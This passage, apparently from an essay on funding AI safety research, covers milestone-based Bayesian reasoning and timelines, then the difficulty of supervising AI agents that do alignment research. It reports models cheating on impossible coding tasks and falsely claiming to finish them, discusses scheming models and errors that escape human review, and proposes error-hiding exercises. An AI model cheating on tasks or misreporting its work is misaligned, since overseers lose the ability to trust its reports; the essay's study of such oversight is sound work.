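Suppose a funder gives an agenda a 0.5 probability of being sound and assumes that an unsound agenda would never reach a given milestone. If a sound agenda would reach it only 20 percent of the time, missing it lowers the funder's estimate only to 0.44. Researchers who miss a milestone tend to say afterward that it was harder than they expected, so the funder should ask them at the start how likely a sound agenda would be to reach it.

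Funders risk stopping slow programmes too soon. Physicists made rapid progress on general relativity for about a decade after 1915, but the field then stagnated until the mid-1950s, when it revived strongly. A rule that ended any programme after ten slow years would have ended this one in the 1930s. Duerr and Fischer use this case to argue against Laudan's rate-of-progress criterion, and point out that a field can be slow simply because few people work on it. A funder should therefore compare an agenda's results with the effort that went into it. But general relativity had passed some impressive tests before it stagnated, and few slow safety agendas have done that.

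The funder can also reduce support for an agenda without ending it. In the example above, cutting agenda B from four researchers to one lowers its chance from 0.21 to 0.08. The agenda keeps more than a third of its chance with a quarter of the staff, and someone will still know how to restart the work if circumstances change.

A safety funder also has to consider when the results will be needed. Suppose one agenda has a 30 percent chance of producing a usable method in three years, and another has a 60 percent chance of producing an equally good one in ten. If dangerous systems arrive in five years, the slow agenda will be too late. If they arrive in 15, both will be in time, and the slow one is twice as likely to help. A funder who thinks these timelines equally likely should value the agendas equally, because the slow one's overall chance of helping is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the same as the fast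 one's. Funders who agree about the science can therefore still stop different programmes because they disagree about timelines.

Slow work can be worth continuing even when timelines are short, because its early results may already be useful and AI systems may help finish it. Whether AI can realistically help finish it depends on how well AI can do the research and how well people can check that research.

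### When AI does the research

AI agents that write code and run experiments make it cheaper to pursue an idea, so a funder could afford to try many more agendas, including strange ones. But the cost of deciding whether to accept the results doesn't fall as much. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine this problem in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). Their worry applies even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the research.

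They distinguish between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task has a clear test of success, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, has no clear test, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. People can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement about them is systematically wrong.

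Many safety experiments have a crisp part and a fuzzy part. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when a weak model supervises a stronger one. They measured how much of the performance gap between the two the stronger model recovers. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60, and the strong model scores 90 when trained on correct answers but 80 when trained on the supervisor's answers. The strong model has then recovered (80 − 60) / (90 − 60), or two thirds, of the gap. Agents can try thousands of training methods and keep those that raise this fraction, and Bowkis and colleagues report that researchers have already used agents this way. But we can't learn from this fraction whether a method that works between two current models would also let people supervise a system more capable than themselves.

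Human researchers make mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, an idea physicists gave up only after experiments and Einstein's theory. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why mistakes by AI agents may be harder to find. Developers train agents on human approval, so the remaining errors will tend to be the ones that people miss. Agents also make mistakes that a human researcher wouldn't. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file and so reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Later agents may use arguments that no human can follow, and they can produce far more work than people have time to read.

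Models already misreport their work. According to developers' figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29 percent of samples. People can usually catch these errors because a sound test shows whether a program works. It would be harder to catch an agent that overstated what an experiment implies about future systems.

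Even correct papers can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose we think there is a 50 percent chance that a new model is scheming, meaning that it strategically pursues a hidden goal. Ten papers each report evidence that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming are 2¹⁰ to 1, and the risk is about 0.1 percent. But suppose they all rely on one theory of how models behave, and provide no evidence either way if that theory is false. If we are 90 percent sure of the theory, the risk is about 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percent, roughly 50 times higher. More papers that rely on the same theory would hardly reduce it.

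Agents make this problem worse because many of them share the same weights and training. A thousand copies of one model may all overlook the same flaw. A funder who wants diverse research should therefore not count each copy as a separate researcher, and should have different models and human reviewers check the important claims using different methods.

Scientists have often corrected such errors by building on earlier work and noticing when it failed. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety researchers can't rely on this, since the failure might be the release of a dangerous system. Their argument is strongest for judgements about systems more capable than we are. If an agent claims that part of a current model represents Texas, researchers can replace that part with the model's representation of California and see how the output changes. Agendas with tests like this will be easier to automate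 safely than those whose claims only a future system could refute.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on questions with known answers. Researchers could give an agent the notes and code from a project that finished after the agent's training cutoff, and see whether it reaches the right conclusions. To learn which kinds of review catch which mistakes, one team could also have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with its own AI assistance, tries to find them.

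Funders could run a similar test on their own decisions by giving an agent old applications whose results came out after its training, asking which ones it would have funded, and comparing its choices with those of the original reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues count steering research among the tasks that are hard to supervise, so a good score wouldn't justify letting the agent control the budget. The test would cover only projects that somebody had funded and outcomes that people could judge within a few years.

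If AI agents do most of the research, Bowkis and colleagues expect human researchers to become more like a funding body evaluating the results of a grant. A high paper count would then be a poor reason to continue an agenda, since agents can produce papers almost without limit. A better milestone would be a result that people outside the project can check. The funder would also have to budget for that checking, because competent human reviewers' time may become the scarcest resource.
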